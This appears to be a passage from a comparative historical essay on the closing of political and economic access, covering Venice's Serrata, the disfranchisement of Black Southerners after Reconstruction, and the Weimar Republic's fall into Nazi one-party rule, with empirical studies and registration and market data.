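The galley trade later became more concentrated, even among nobles. After 1380 about two-thirds of noble families took part in it. Between 1495 and 1529, 30 people from 17 families owned 38 percent of all the shares in the galleys. Owners who controlled a whole convoy could fix prices. In 1506 the merchant Michiel da Lezze told his son to join the other galley operators in pushing down the price of wool in Valencia. The operators then pushed up its price in Venice.

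Few could pay for a convoy alone, so families raised money through marriage. Puga and Trefler mapped 6,959 marriages between noble families from 1400 to 1599. They gave a family a high score if it often married into other high-scoring families. In the fifteenth century, the top-scoring tenth of families all came from the quarter that had held the most council seats before 1297. Twelve of these top families held half of the galley shares between 1495 and 1529. None of the families admitted during the closure became important in the marriage network.

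This is good evidence that the old families stayed dominant, but weaker evidence of how they did it. A large clan would tend to have more men on the council and more children to marry off, so its size alone could produce some of the link between seats and marriages.

A seat on the Great Council did not protect the families admitted during the closure from poverty, and after the plague of 1348 many nobles were poor. But they could still vote, and in 1367, on the fifth attempt, they won a law that gave the council control over appointments to government jobs, which rich patrons had been handing to their own clients. Over the following decades, the council reserved particular jobs for poor nobles, which gave the most recently admitted families their own reason to keep others out. It also tightened the definition of nobility so that fewer people could claim the jobs.

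### Historians who see continuity or stability

Some historians doubt that 1297 was a turning point. Frederic Lane emphasised that the reform enlarged the council, and Stanley Chojnacki argued that new families could enter for another seven or eight decades. A lecture from the University of Padua presents the reform as a response to war with Genoa, when Venice needed more people to take part in government. The war may well explain why the council grew, but not why it kept raising the barrier to new men until 1323.

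Ruggiero replies to Chojnacki that most of the new families came in soon after 1297, so an average over the whole century hides the closure. A list of minor officials supports this. Reinhold Mueller, who edited the closure laws for *Venice and the Veneto during the Renaissance* (Knapton, Law and Smith 2014), noticed that small, little-known families appear in the list until 1317, but only one does after 1323. He only skimmed the list, but the date agrees with the laws.

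Others see the closure as a trade-off that gave Venice a stable republic. COVE's *The Serrata of the Great Council* compares Venice with its neighbours, which were also trying to end decades of unrest. Florence gave power to its guilds in 1293, and Padua and Ferrara accepted the rule of one man, whereas Venice kept a republic by defining which families could govern it. North and colleagues expect a limited access order to keep the peace in a similar way.

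But the peace took a long time to arrive. According to Puga and Trefler, the years from 1300 to 1355 were the most violent inside Venice between 976 and the end of the republic. The later calm may owe as much to the Council of Ten as to agreement among the families. Accounts of general harmony also call for caution, because the rulers had an interest in spreading them. *Justifying the Serrata* (Orlando 2021) examines how the ruling class justified the change and disguised its extent.

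Venice's prosperity after the closure is a more serious difficulty for the view that closure brings quick decline. Plague and war with Genoa hurt Venice in the fourteenth century, but its trade recovered after 1380. In the fifteenth century it conquered much of the nearby mainland and expanded its production of woollen cloth, glass and printed books. By the middle of the sixteenth century, industry had overtaken shipping as the main source of growth. Puga and Trefler think the restrictions on trade helped push people into manufacturing. They have no continuous record of incomes or wealth, so nobody can say how much richer an open Venice would have been.

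The government could therefore exclude most merchants from the best trade without soon running short of money. The nobles had little financial reason to reopen the council, and the people they had excluded had no vote to force them to. Hereditary nobles still governed Venice when the republic fell in 1797.

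## The American South after 1877: equal rights withdrawn by race

Black men in the southern United States had equal political rights under the national constitution and used them for years before losing them, whereas most Venetians never had the rights that the Serrata reserved for a few families. North and colleagues count the United States as an open access order from about 1850, so by their dating this loss happened within an open access order.

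Three constitutional amendments created equal rights after the Civil War. The Thirteenth (1865) abolished slavery. The Fourteenth (1868) required the states to give everyone due process and equal protection of the laws, and the Fifteenth (1870) prohibited governments from denying the vote because of race. During Reconstruction, federal troops occupied the defeated states, which allowed former slaves to vote. *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (Naidu 2012) reports that 75 percent of eligible Black men voted in Louisiana in 1876, and 78 percent in South Carolina. In 1868 Black members held 74 of the 128 seats in South Carolina's legislature. Elsewhere Black men served as sheriffs, tax collectors and justices of the peace, and Republican officials levied property taxes to pay for public schools.

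These gains depended on enforcement. *Was Freedom Road a Dead End* (2025) measures how strongly the government enforced civil rights in each place by the locations of federal troops and the Freedmen's Bureau, the agency that assisted former slaves. Black people advanced further where enforcement was stronger, and the difference lasted into the early twentieth century, although it was smaller in cotton-plantation areas. The government may have sent troops to places that already differed in other ways, so enforcement may not explain all of the difference.

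### Cruikshank and private violence

Armed groups such as the Ku Klux Klan and the White Leagues attacked Black voters throughout Reconstruction. In the 1873 Colfax massacre in Louisiana, white attackers killed more than 100 Black people, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Cruikshank*. Federal prosecutors charged some of the attackers under the Enforcement Act of 1870, which made it a felony to conspire against a citizen's exercise of a right "granted or secured" by the Constitution or federal law. A jury convicted three of them, but in March 1876 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the convictions, as the Supreme Court Historical Society's *United States v. Cruikshank* (2025) recounts.

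In *United States v. Cruikshank et al*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether each right in the indictment came from the federal government. The rights to assemble and to bear arms did not, because the First and Second Amendments stopped only Congress from interfering with them. The Fourteenth Amendment did not help the victims either, because it restrained state governments and the killers were private citizens.

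The Court held that the right to vote came from the states, while the right not to face racial discrimination in voting came from the federal government. The counts about voting failed because they did not allege that the attackers had acted because of race. Chief Justice Morrison Waite wrote that the United States had no power "to do mere police duty in the States". Other counts did allege a racial motive, but the Court rejected them as too vague because they named no particular right.

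After Cruikshank, Black citizens under attack from their neighbours had to rely mainly on their state for protection. They might get none if the state's officials were too weak to prosecute or sympathised with the attackers. The ruling still allowed federal cases about racial discrimination in voting, and prosecutors kept bringing them into the 1890s.

### The federal retreat

As the army gradually left the South during the 1870s, white Democrats used violence and fraud to regain control of the state governments. They regained the last of these with the settlement of the disputed presidential election of 1876. The new governments cut taxes and spending and passed labour and tenancy laws that favoured landowners.

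Naidu's account suggests that Black Southerners still had some political influence before the states wrote their exclusion into law. This challenges the political scientist V. O. Key's argument that exclusion was already complete by then. Eleven Black Republicans from the South sat in Congress between 1877 and 1901, and in the 1880s independent and Republican candidates won between a third and half of the vote for governor. Even Democrats who manipulated Black votes often had to provide jobs or public services in return.

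In 1890 Democrats in Congress blocked a bill to increase federal supervision of elections, and in 1894 they repealed the Enforcement Acts. Republicans, by then more concerned with the northern economy and foreign policy, accepted this. Their retreat counts against the theory that durable parties keep an order open. The Republican Party was old and strong enough to survive defeat, and Black Southerners had voted for it overwhelmingly, but it stopped defending them. The retreat fits Weingast's game better, since white Northerners had little reason to fear that they would lose the vote next.

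The federal government now tolerated even the violent overthrow of an elected city government. On 10 November 1898, armed white men in Wilmington, North Carolina, forced out a coalition of Republicans and Populists, the party of discontented farmers. A state commission later concluded that white businessmen and former Confederate soldiers had planned the insurrection, according to History News Network's *Wilmington, N.C., Revisits a Bloody 1898 Day and Reflects*. The Christian Science Monitor's *New bid to find truth about old race riot* describes the Secret Nine, a group of businessmen and politicians who directed trained paramilitaries. It puts the deaths at up to 100, but nobody knows the true number.

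The Jacksonville Daily News reported that the attackers faced no penalty and the federal government did not intervene. LeRae Umfleet, the state historian who investigated the coup, told The Christian Science Monitor that it proved the Democrats "could do whatever they wanted and get away with it". The state then passed laws that took the vote from most of its Black citizens.

### Impersonal wording, enforced by race

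The Fifteenth Amendment was still in force, so no state could openly reserve the vote for white men. Mississippi's constitution of 1890 instead restricted Black voting through a poll tax and a literacy test. By 1892 only about 9,000 Black voters were registered there, according to EBSCO's *Mississippi Constitution Disfranchises Black Voters*. The other southern states adopted similar measures over the next two decades, while general laws were replacing special favours in much of the country.

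Louisiana's constitution of 1898 restricted Black men's voting through rules that did not mention race. 64 Parishes' *Louisiana Constitution of 1898* quotes Thomas Semmes, who chaired the convention's judiciary committee, as saying that the delegates had met "to establish the supremacy of the white race". A voter had to show receipts for two years of a one-dollar poll tax and either pass a literacy test or own property worth at least $300.

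These rules would have excluded many poor white men too, so the convention added an exemption. A man could skip the literacy and property requirements if he, his father or his grandfather had been a voter at the start of 1867, before Black men in Louisiana could vote. Only 111 Black men registered this way, by declaring that their fathers were white voters. Venice had used the same kind of hereditary test in 1323. But Louisiana's exemption was open only to men who were already adults, and those who did not claim it before 1 September 1898 lost it permanently, according to the text in BlackPast's *(1898) Louisiana Grandfather Clause* (2010).

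Enforcement turned the literacy test into an identity rule. A literacy requirement can be impersonal if every applicant reads the same passage and is judged by a fixed standard. Louisiana set no standard, so the local registrar decided who passed. After the Supreme Court struck down the grandfather clause in 1915, the state added a new test that required applicants to interpret a section of the state or federal constitution. The registrar chose the section and judged the answer, so he could ask one man about the right to worship and another about writs of mandamus and quo warranto.

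*Suppressing Black Votes* (Keele, Cubbison and White, 2021) used registration records to measure the effect of this interpretation test. In the Louisiana parishes (counties) that used the test, Black registration fell by nearly 30 percentage points, while white registration hardly changed. This is strong evidence of selective enforcement, because if registrars had applied the test evenly, it should have removed at least some white voters too.

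The registration figures for the 1890s need more care. *64 Parishes* gives most of them, and *The Louisiana Story* gives those for 1888.

| Date | Black voters registered | White voters registered |
|---|---|---|
| 1888 | 127,923 | 126,884 |
| 1897 | 130,344 | 164,088 |
| January 1898 | 12,902 | 74,133 |
| 1900 | 5,320 | 125,437 |

About 94 percent of the fall in Black voter registration in Louisiana came before the 1898 constitutional convention met, under new registration laws that the legislature had already passed. Accounts of disfranchisement often attribute the whole fall to the constitution. Equal Justice Initiative's *On this day May 12, 1898*, for example, says that Black registration fell from 130,000 to 5,000 as a result of it. The earlier laws also removed more than half of the white voters. The smaller electorate then approved the convention by 36,178 votes to 7,578, and the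 delegates put the constitution into effect without asking the voters to ratify it.

Between January 1898 and 1900, Black registration fell by a further 59 percent while white registration rose by 69 percent. The constitution therefore did more to make Black exclusion permanent and return white men to the rolls than to shrink the Black electorate. By 1922 only 598 Black voters remained. The exemption for white men also resembles the bribe in Weingast's game, because it let poor white farmers, who had sometimes allied with Black voters against the Democrats, keep their vote.

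### Schools, land and wages

Naidu estimated the effects of the voting laws by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border between 1870 and 1920. Such counties usually had similar soil, crops and racial attitudes, but one state often adopted a poll tax or literacy test before the other. He measured how each county changed when its state adopted such a law, and subtracted the change in its neighbour over the same years.

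Each law reduced turnout by 8 to 12 percent in presidential elections and by 20 to 22 percent in elections for governor. Turnout had not been falling faster in the affected counties beforehand, which makes it more likely that the laws caused the drop. The number of teachers per child fell by 10 to 23 percent in Black schools and did not change significantly in white schools. The Black population fell by about 4 percent as people left, yet the value of an acre of farmland rose by about 3.5 percent.

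Naidu attributes the rise in land values, despite the departure of workers, to landowners' expectation of paying less tax for Black schools, which outweighed the cost of scarcer labour. From changes in land prices and migration, he estimates that Black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15 percent of their annual income, while landowners gained 12 percent. Poor white people gained little.

The results for voting and schools are more reliable than those for land. When Naidu used every southern county, not just those on borders, the effects on turnout and schools were similar, but the rise in land values was about half as large and no longer statistically significant. He also no longer found a fall in the Black share of the population. Short moves across borders may have exaggerated the differences between neighbouring counties, although he found similar results when he compared counties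 further apart. The income estimates also depend on his model of the labour market.

Being able to leave gave Black workers some protection against mistreatment by officials. Naidu cites the economic historian Robert Margo, who found that the threat of losing labour led local governments to provide some schooling for people who could not vote. In 1910 North Carolina's school superintendent warned that cutting Black schools further would drive workers away. But this threat did not restore the vote, and to keep labour cheap, landowners used laws that made it harder to change employers. They also hired convicts from the state for the same purpose.

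Exclusion by race also extended to business. *Violence and Economic Activity* (Cook 2013) describes how segregation kept Black inventors out of the commercial districts where patent attorneys, all of them white, had their offices. Garrett Morgan, who invented a gas mask, sold it by posing as a Native American inventor whose assistant was called Garrett Morgan. When fire chiefs in southern cities discovered who he was, their orders fell sharply.

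Cook also tried to measure the effect of violence on invention. Patent records do not list an inventor's race, so she identified Black inventors from surveys of patent attorneys, directories, obituaries and other sources. She found 726 patents granted to them between 1870 and 1940, and tested whether they patented less when there were more lynchings, riots and segregation laws. In the national data, growth in Black patenting was 13 to 14 percent lower when there was a major riot. From the state data, she estimated that violence had prevented more than 1,100 further patents.

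*Can We Detect the Effects of Racial Violence on Patenting*, a reanalysis of the version of these estimates that Cook published in 2014, concludes that they are unreliable. *Flawed Research of Fed Governor Lisa Cook*, an article by the same author in The Daily Economy, sets out the main objections. An application took 1.4 years on average to become a patent, so a riot should reduce applications at once and grants about a year later, but Cook's data show neither effect. The link between violence and patenting also disappears when her state figures are added up to make a national total. The state figures include only five riots, compared with 35 in the national series.

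Cook's count of patents may also be far too low. *Reassessing the Contributions of Black Inventors to the Golden Age of Innovation*, which links patents to census records, estimates that Black Americans produced more than 50,000. If that is even roughly right for the years Cook studied, she found less than 2 percent of them. Her critic still thinks violence probably discouraged Black inventors, and cases such as Morgan's support that. But the figure of 1,100 missing patents should not count as evidence of how far the economy closed.

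### Closure without a concentration of force

Unlike Venice's rulers, those in the South closed access without building up a central force. The federal government had the strongest army in the country but chose to withdraw it, so nobody had to take control of it. Scattered private groups carried out the coercion, and local officials would not or could not stop them.

This was a failure of the first condition of open access, the state's monopoly on legitimate violence. A private group that can kill voters without punishment shares the state's coercive power, even if it holds no office. A government can therefore end open access by choosing not to protect some of its citizens. The victims also find it harder to prove a breach, because the state can deny responsibility for what private citizens did, as Cruikshank showed.

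Private violence alone did not stop Black men from voting. They continued to vote in large numbers for years after federal troops left, until state laws excluded nearly all of them. Under those laws, registrars could peacefully carry out much of the voter suppression that had previously relied on armed men.

### Reversion, enclave or unfinished transition

For Black Southerners, the case comes close to meeting all five parts of the test for reversion. They had held and used the right to vote. The rules depended on ancestry, and officials enforced them by race. Private groups and state governments used force, and for decades no court or election brought a lasting end to the barriers. The economic part is the least certain, because Black Southerners were shut out of the economy less completely than out of politics. They could still own farms and firms, but on worse terms and with little protection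 from the courts.

The case does not meet the test for the country as a whole, because parties continued to compete for the presidency and Congress, and most white Americans could still start a company under general laws. This supports calling it a partial reversion.

The political scientist Robert Mickey calls the southern states of this period authoritarian enclaves, meaning undemocratic one-party regimes inside a democratic country. National elections could therefore stay competitive while elections in Louisiana did not. Southern landowners were strongly represented in Congress, where they could block federal intervention. Naidu cites research suggesting that southern members also weakened New Deal welfare programmes that might have made farm workers less dependent on their employers.

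A third view is that access in the South had never been open. Reconstruction lasted little more than a decade, and the army imposed its reforms on white elites who rejected them, whereas North and colleagues expect a lasting transition to begin among elites. On this view, the South shows that an occupying army cannot complete a society's transition, and we can learn little from it about orders that have been open for generations.

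That objection is a good reason not to treat the South as proof that a mature open access order can collapse. But if access in the South was not open even in the 1870s, when Black men voted and held office, the theorists' date of 1850 for the American transition is even harder to defend. What happened to Black citizens is best described as a partial reversion, and the governments that resulted as enclaves.

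### Federal enforcement in the 1960s

The federal government's willingness to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment changed between 1870 and the 1960s, though the amendment's text did not. Court cases alone worked slowly, because a state that lost one device for keeping Black citizens from voting could adopt another. Louisiana, for example, replaced the grandfather clause with the interpretation test, which became its main barrier after the Supreme Court ended the all-white Democratic primary in 1944.

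In *United States v. State of Louisiana* (1963), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana struck down that test, calling it "a sophisticated scheme to disfranchise Negroes". The judges considered the law's history and how registrars had applied it, as well as its wording. The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 1965.

Congress passed the Voting Rights Act the same year. The economic historian Gavin Wright writes that Black registration in the areas the act targeted jumped "almost overnight". In 1967 Louisiana elected its first Black state legislator since disfranchisement. But the gap in turnout between the North and the South in federal elections did not close completely until 2014.

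The recovery shows that a partial reversion can be undone, even after about seventy years. It depended on a national government that the enclaves had not captured and that had its own courts, money and police. Black Southerners could organise and protest, and many did at great risk, but they could not vote out the state governments that had taken away their votes. If a national government reverted in the same way, its citizens would have no higher government to appeal to.

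## Germany, 1924 to 1938: open access lost under a one-party state

In Germany after January 1933, unlike in the American South, the national government itself closed off politics and much of the economy, and nobody inside the country managed to reopen them. If the Weimar Republic was an open access order, Germany is the strongest candidate for a case in which such an order failed.

### How open Weimar was

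The German economy opened long before German politics did. Under a trade law of 1861, men and women could start a business whatever their status, race or religion, and from 1870 founders could set up a joint-stock company simply by registering it. In the Empire of 1871 to 1918, adult men elected the national parliament, the Reichstag, but the emperor chose the chancellor, so no party could win control of the government at an election. Reckendrees therefore classes the Empire as a limited access order, but a very mature one, because its courts and property rights served ordinary citizens as well as elites.

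The constitution of 1919 added political competition. Men and women aged 20 and over elected both the Reichstag and the president, and citizens could form any party or club that did not break the criminal law. Reckendrees dates open access only from 1924, because the early republic did not control its armed forces. By then the government had ended the hyperinflation of 1923 and secured foreign loans. In 1926 it dismissed the army's commander, Hans von Seeckt, whose officers had been rearming in secret without fully informing the cabinet. Secret rearmament continued, but the government now helped manage it.

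Reckendrees also looked for signs that politicians were creating rents for their allies. In the mid-1920s heavy industry and shipbuilding received subsidies, but parliament controlled them, newspapers could debate them, and the politicians who granted them did not profit. He found one clear exception, in which the government secretly paid German-owned companies in Polish Upper Silesia to keep Germans employed there because it hoped to reclaim the territory. The companies could then blackmail the government. Since every open access order has some favours of this kind, he concludes that Germany met all the conditions from 1924 to 1930.

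### Cartels, parties and the case against

Lamoreaux and Wallis deny that Germany had completed the transition to open access. They argue that Germany adopted impersonal rules in company law around 1870 but never extended them much further. Until the turn of the century, Germans could face criminal penalties for holding a meeting without permission, and even credit cooperatives feared harassment.

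Lamoreaux and Wallis also point to cartels, agreements between competing firms to fix prices or divide a market. German courts enforced these agreements, so firms could use the state to protect their rents. Lamoreaux and Wallis regard cartels as bundles of identity rules and note that cartels dominated large parts of the economy by the time the Nazis took power.

The restrictions on meetings are evidence against open access under the Empire, but not under the republic that replaced it. The cartels are a more serious objection to calling the republic an open access order. Reckendrees replies that firms joined them voluntarily, that the contracts bound only the members, and that Britain and France also tolerated cartels. The courts would enforce a cartel contract for any firms that signed one, so the rule was impersonal in form. Many cartels still kept newcomers out, which made the economy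 less open in practice than it was under company law. But until 1933 a new firm did not need a minister's permission to compete with them.

Lamoreaux and Wallis's other objection is that Germany never developed a consolidated party system. It did have durable parties, such as the Social Democrats and the Catholic Centre Party, which were both about fifty years old by 1924. But the three parties that fully supported the constitution won only 43 to 50 percent of the vote between 1920 and 1930. They often governed with the German People's Party, a business party that had accepted democracy because it saw no workable alternative.

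Steven Webb's view lies between these positions. He thinks Germany attempted the transition and perhaps achieved it for a few years, but he sees the Nazis as a result of the breakdown of the pre-1914 order.

Reckendrees concedes that an unfinished transition and a failed open access order may differ only in degree. He still prefers to call Weimar a failed open access order, partly because the theorists hold the United States to a looser standard. Even if he is right, Weimar had only six years of open access and most of its adults had grown up under an emperor, so it is weak evidence about societies that have been open for generations.

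### The general strike of 1920

The republic had survived an armed attack before its most stable years began. In 1919 the government had no reliable army or police, so it used the Freikorps, private units led by right-wing officers, to put down a revolt by the radical left. In March 1920 some of these troops defied the government's order to disband, occupied Berlin and declared a nationalist official, Wolfgang Kapp, chancellor, while the army's leaders stayed neutral.

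The trade unions called a general strike, and many industrialists declared their support for the republic. Senior civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders. The coup collapsed within days because Kapp held the government buildings but could not make anyone run the country for him. The strike worked because Kapp depended on people's cooperation, which a ruler with automated forces that cannot strike might not need.

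The strike against the Kapp Putsch is a good example of the coordinated protest that North and colleagues expect from independent organisations. The strikers were hard to replace because inflation was keeping employment high. Nearly everyone could also recognise soldiers marching into the capital as a breach, which satisfied the consensus condition.

### From a budget dispute to rule by decree

The republic rested on a bargain that leading employers and unions had made in November 1918, when a socialist revolution seemed possible. The employers accepted unions, collective wage agreements and an eight-hour day, and in return the unions accepted private ownership. If the two sides could not agree on wages, a state arbitrator decided. Each side therefore had reason to make extreme demands and leave the compromise to the arbitrator, and could blame the republic if the decision disappointed it.

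Heavy industry began to abandon the compromise before the Depression. In the autumn of 1928, employers locked out 240,000 workers in a dispute over pay. Over the next two years, opponents of collective bargaining took over many industry associations from supporters of the compromise.

The governing coalition broke up in March 1930 over unemployment insurance, which employers and workers had paid for in equal shares since 1927. As unemployment rose, the scheme ran short of money. The Social Democrats wanted higher contributions and the People's Party wanted lower benefits. Chancellor Hermann Müller, a Social Democrat, resigned when the two parties could not agree. No chancellor had a Reichstag majority again until March 1933.

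The constitution let the president issue emergency decrees, and from the summer of 1930 Chancellor Heinrich Brüning governed through decrees that President Paul von Hindenburg signed. Brüning cut wages and benefits during the slump, partly to persuade other countries that Germany could not pay reparations for the First World War. The Nazi share of the vote rose from 2.6 percent in 1928 to 18 percent in 1930 and 37 percent in July 1932. A chancellor now needed the president's confidence more than he needed a parliamentary majority, so a few people around Hindenburg could decide who governed.

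According to the double balance, an open economy should have produced organisations that defended open politics. German firms could still register, trade and sign contracts in 1930, but many of their leaders blamed parliament for high wages and welfare spending. They also remembered the Empire, which had given them open markets without making the government answer to voters. Reckendrees concludes that firms may not defend political access while their own economic access seems safe. He suggests that an open access order also needs a widely shared belief that closing politics is illegitimate.

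He also puts much of the blame on international conditions. Reparations, trade barriers and the gold standard, which prevented Germany from devaluing its currency, left its governments few ways to fight the Depression. He finds it easy to imagine the republic surviving without these constraints. Nobody can test that, but it is a reason not to attribute the collapse to open access alone.

### Clubs and Nazi recruitment

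Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017), in *Bowling for Fascism*, found that the Nazi Party tended to recruit more members in German towns with more associations per resident. Historians had once thought that it recruited mainly isolated people with few social ties. The study compared a sample of Nazi membership cards with surviving directories from 229 towns and cities in the 1920s, which listed 22,127 associations. Almost half of these were sports clubs, choirs, gymnastics clubs or groups of animal breeders.

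In towns with more associations per resident than the median, about 35 people per 1,000 joined the Nazi Party between 1925 and January 1933, compared with 28 in other towns. Among towns of similar size, with similar shares of Catholics and blue-collar workers, party membership grew at least 15 percent faster where the density of associations was one standard deviation higher. The link held for both civic and military clubs, and for clubs that brought different social groups together.

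The clubs gave party members an audience that already trusted them. Emil Wissner, a salesman in Marburg, belonged to two gymnastics clubs and an association of white-collar employees. He joined the party in 1929 and recruited many new members through these groups. Among Nazis who lived in places without a local branch, those with at least four such connections were 18 times more likely to found one than those with none.

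It is fairly likely that the clubs themselves helped the Nazi Party. To check whether nationalist towns simply had more clubs, Satyanath and colleagues used the density of associations in the 1860s, long before the party existed, and found that it also predicted Nazi recruitment. Where records survive, towns that had sent delegates to the democratic congresses of 1848 tended to have more clubs in the 1920s. Those delegates supported universal rights, so the clubs probably did not grow out of an early form of Nazi opinion. The clubs affected elections much less than recruitment, adding an estimated 1.4 percentage points to the Nazi vote in both 1930 and 1933, when the party averaged 18.4 and 40 percent in these towns.

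These results count against the claim that independent organisations protect open access. An organisation makes it easier for its members to act together, whatever their aim. In 1920 unions used this to stop a coup, and a few years later Nazi activists used choirs and gymnastics clubs to build a party that would abolish the unions. The number of associations in a country is therefore a poor guide to how well they will defend its institutions.

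Satyanath and colleagues add that the link between associations and Nazi recruitment varied with political stability. They ranked the German states by how long the same government and party had stayed in office, and how long a party loyal to the constitution had governed. Outside Prussia, denser associations strongly predicted recruitment in the less stable states but not in the more stable ones. In Prussia, which had nearly two-thirds of Germany's people, the link was weak and could have arisen by chance.

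Prussia had much the same democratic coalition from 1919 to 1932. Its constitution prevented deputies from bringing down a government unless they could agree on a new one. Its interior ministry acted against Nazi and Communist paramilitaries, banned uniforms in public, and stopped Hitler from speaking there for long periods. Clubs may do less harm when a government works and enforces the law against private armies. But only a few states were stable, and they may have differed from the others in ways the ranking does not measure.

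### The Prussian police and the closure of politics

The party's mass membership also supplied its militia, the storm troopers or SA. The peace treaty of 1919 limited the German army to 100,000 men. According to Satyanath and colleagues, the army concluded from a war game in 1932 that the SA had a good chance of winning a civil war. This pushed the army's leaders to seek a deal with the more moderate Nazis.

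Street fighting between Nazis, Communists and the police was dangerous because of who was involved, even though Germany's homicide rate was not unusually high. Reckendrees puts the rate at about 1.2 per 100,000 people, roughly a tenth of the American rate. The army doubted it could defeat a party's militia, so it no longer had a secure monopoly on force, and Germany was already failing the first condition of open access before Hitler took office.

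Prussia's police were the main civilian force that could have resisted Hitler. On 20 July 1932 Chancellor Franz von Papen used a presidential decree to remove the Prussian government, which controlled them, three days after a Nazi march through Altona had led to fighting in which 18 people died. The Social Democrats and the unions decided against a general strike like the one that had helped defeat the Kapp Putsch in 1920. More than five million people were out of work and might have replaced the strikers, and many industrialists had turned against the republic. Papen's order also carried the president's signature, so officials could tell themselves they were obeying the law.

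In the November 1932 elections the Nazis lost 34 seats, and they and their nationalist allies won only 41.4 percent of the vote. Hindenburg nevertheless appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, after pressure from right-wing politicians and businessmen. Hitler's cabinet contained only two other Nazis, and his conservative partners expected to control him. But one of the two, Hermann Göring, became Prussia's interior minister and took over the police force that Papen had seized.

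| Date in 1933 | Change |
|---|---|
| 22 February | Göring begins enrolling SA and SS men as auxiliary police in Prussia |
| 28 February | A decree suspends civil liberties after a fire at the Reichstag |
| 23 March | The Enabling Act lets the cabinet make laws without parliament |
| 7 April | A new law removes Jews and political opponents from the civil service |
| 2 May | The SA occupies union offices, and the unions cease to exist |
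| 14 July | The Nazi party becomes the only legal party |
| 15 July | The economics minister gains the power to force firms into cartels |

The auxiliary police numbered about 50,000. Men who had been attacking their opponents in the street could now arrest them. Private groups in the American South kept their coercive power because officials did not stop them, whereas in Prussia the minister gave such groups the state's authority.

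The Nazis won only 44 percent of the vote in March, even after these arrests began. The Enabling Act needed two-thirds of the votes cast, so the government kept the Communist deputies away. Every other party except the Social Democrats voted for the act, including the Centre Party, although it was one of the oldest parties in the country and had helped to found the republic.

Each step in the closure had a legal basis, or at least appeared to. That made it harder for citizens to agree on when the government had broken the rules, as they had done in 1920. By the time the breach was plain to everyone, the organisations that could have coordinated a response were gone.

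### Rights become privileges

The civil service law of April 1933 made ancestry a qualification for public employment. Officials soon defined a "non-Aryan" as anyone with at least one Jewish parent or grandparent, so a teacher or judge who met every professional standard could still lose his post because of one grandparent. The law at first exempted some people, including veterans who had fought at the front, but later rules removed these exemptions.

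The law on cartels changed the economy in a similar way. Firms had previously chosen whether to join a cartel, and outsiders could compete with it if they were strong enough. The minister could now order a firm to join, and could forbid new factories or the expansion of existing ones in an industry, which gave officials control over entry. The government had banned rival parties only a day earlier, so access to politics and the economy was closing at the same time, as the double balance predicts.

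Private companies dismissed Jewish managers although no law required it. Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger (2021), in *Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance*, traced about 30,000 senior positions at 655 firms listed in Berlin. People of Jewish origin held 15.8 percent of these positions in 1932, when Jews made up 0.8 percent of the population. Their share fell by about a third in 1933 and almost to zero by 1938. Deutsche Bank had forced out its chief executive, Oscar Wassermann, and another executive, Theodor Frank, by June 1933.

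For several years, most Jewish owners who sold their firms did so under pressure from boycotts, lost contracts and threats, often for much less than the firms were worth. In November 1938 the government banned Jews from running shops and workshops from January 1939. In December it gave officials the power to order the sale of any Jewish-owned business, so the right to own a firm now depended openly on ancestry.

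Huber and colleagues found that the share prices of companies the public regarded as Jewish fell after 1935 but had recovered by 1943, after non-Jews had taken over all of them. The businesses kept much of their value to investors, but the people who had built them had lost their right to that value.

### What political ties were worth

Investors began to price in the new privileges before the government had written many of them into law. For *Betting on Hitler*, Ferguson and Voth collected monthly share prices for 751 firms on the Berlin exchange. They counted a firm as connected if one of its executives or board members had given money to the party, Hitler or Göring, or had given the party other political support, such as financing a group that advised it on the economy. About one firm in seven was connected, but these included many of the largest and together made up more than half of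 the market's value.

Between January and March 1933, shares in connected firms rose by about 7 percent on average, while those in other firms barely moved. Ferguson and Voth put the gain from political ties at 5 to 8 percent, after testing for differences between industries and using several definitions of a connection. The two groups had risen by similar amounts between November and January, before Hitler took office. This suggests that the later gap was not simply due to large firms recovering faster from the Depression, although connected firms were about five times as large as the others on average.

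German shares rose 12 percent between mid-January and June 1933, about as much as British and French shares and far less than American ones, so the market as a whole did not react unusually well to Hitler. Investors seem instead to have expected the new government to treat firms according to their loyalties. Ferguson and Voth used prices from around the tenth of each month, so the gap between firms with Nazi ties and other firms had opened before the Enabling Act passed.

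Some of the connections dated from after Hitler's appointment. On 20 February 1933 Göring invited industrialists and financiers to his residence, where Hitler told them that private enterprise was incompatible with democracy. Göring promised that the coming election would be "the last one for the next 10 years", and the guests helped raise three million marks for the campaign. The results were the same when Ferguson and Voth counted only firms whose leaders had attended the meeting. Their study therefore shows that ties to the party were valuable, but it does not show that big business put Hitler in power. The historian Henry Turner found that large corporations had rarely given the Nazis money before 1933.

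Firms that lost their Jewish managers did worse. The average firm that had employed Jewish managers had to replace 22 percent of its management. Huber and colleagues estimate that its share price fell by about 10 percent compared with other firms and had not recovered ten years later. Its dividends fell by about 7.5 percent, and its return on assets by 4.1 percentage points. The share price fell only where the dismissed managers had made up much of the firm's university-educated management or had provided many of its links to other companies. This is good evidence that the firms suffered from losing these particular managers, and not just from general hostility towards firms associated with Jews.

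In total, the dismissals reduced the market value of firms listed in Berlin by an amount equal to 1.8 percent of Germany's annual national product. This is a large loss from one form of discrimination, and it leaves out the losses to universities, hospitals and smaller firms. But the loss was spread over many shareholders and came while the economy was recovering from the Depression. The government could ignore it, especially once it no longer faced an opposition in elections. In Germany, as in Venice, the economic damage from exclusion came too slowly to stop it.

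### Which owners were safe

If Weimar was open, Germany after 1933 meets every part of the test for reversion. Citizens lost rights they had been using, the rules depended on ancestry and loyalty, politics and the economy closed, and the government could force people to comply. The closure lasted until foreign armies defeated Germany in 1945, and only the western part of the country then became an open access order.

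Nazi Germany may not have become an ordinary limited access order, because the groups that supported Hitler could not reliably defend their share of power against him. He had the SA's leaders killed in 1934 and gradually took command of the army. Reckendrees doubts that the term "limited access order" fits the dictatorship. Most of the business groups that wanted a more authoritarian government had not wanted this one, and he quotes the historian Gerald Feldman's remark that "they got more than they bargained for".

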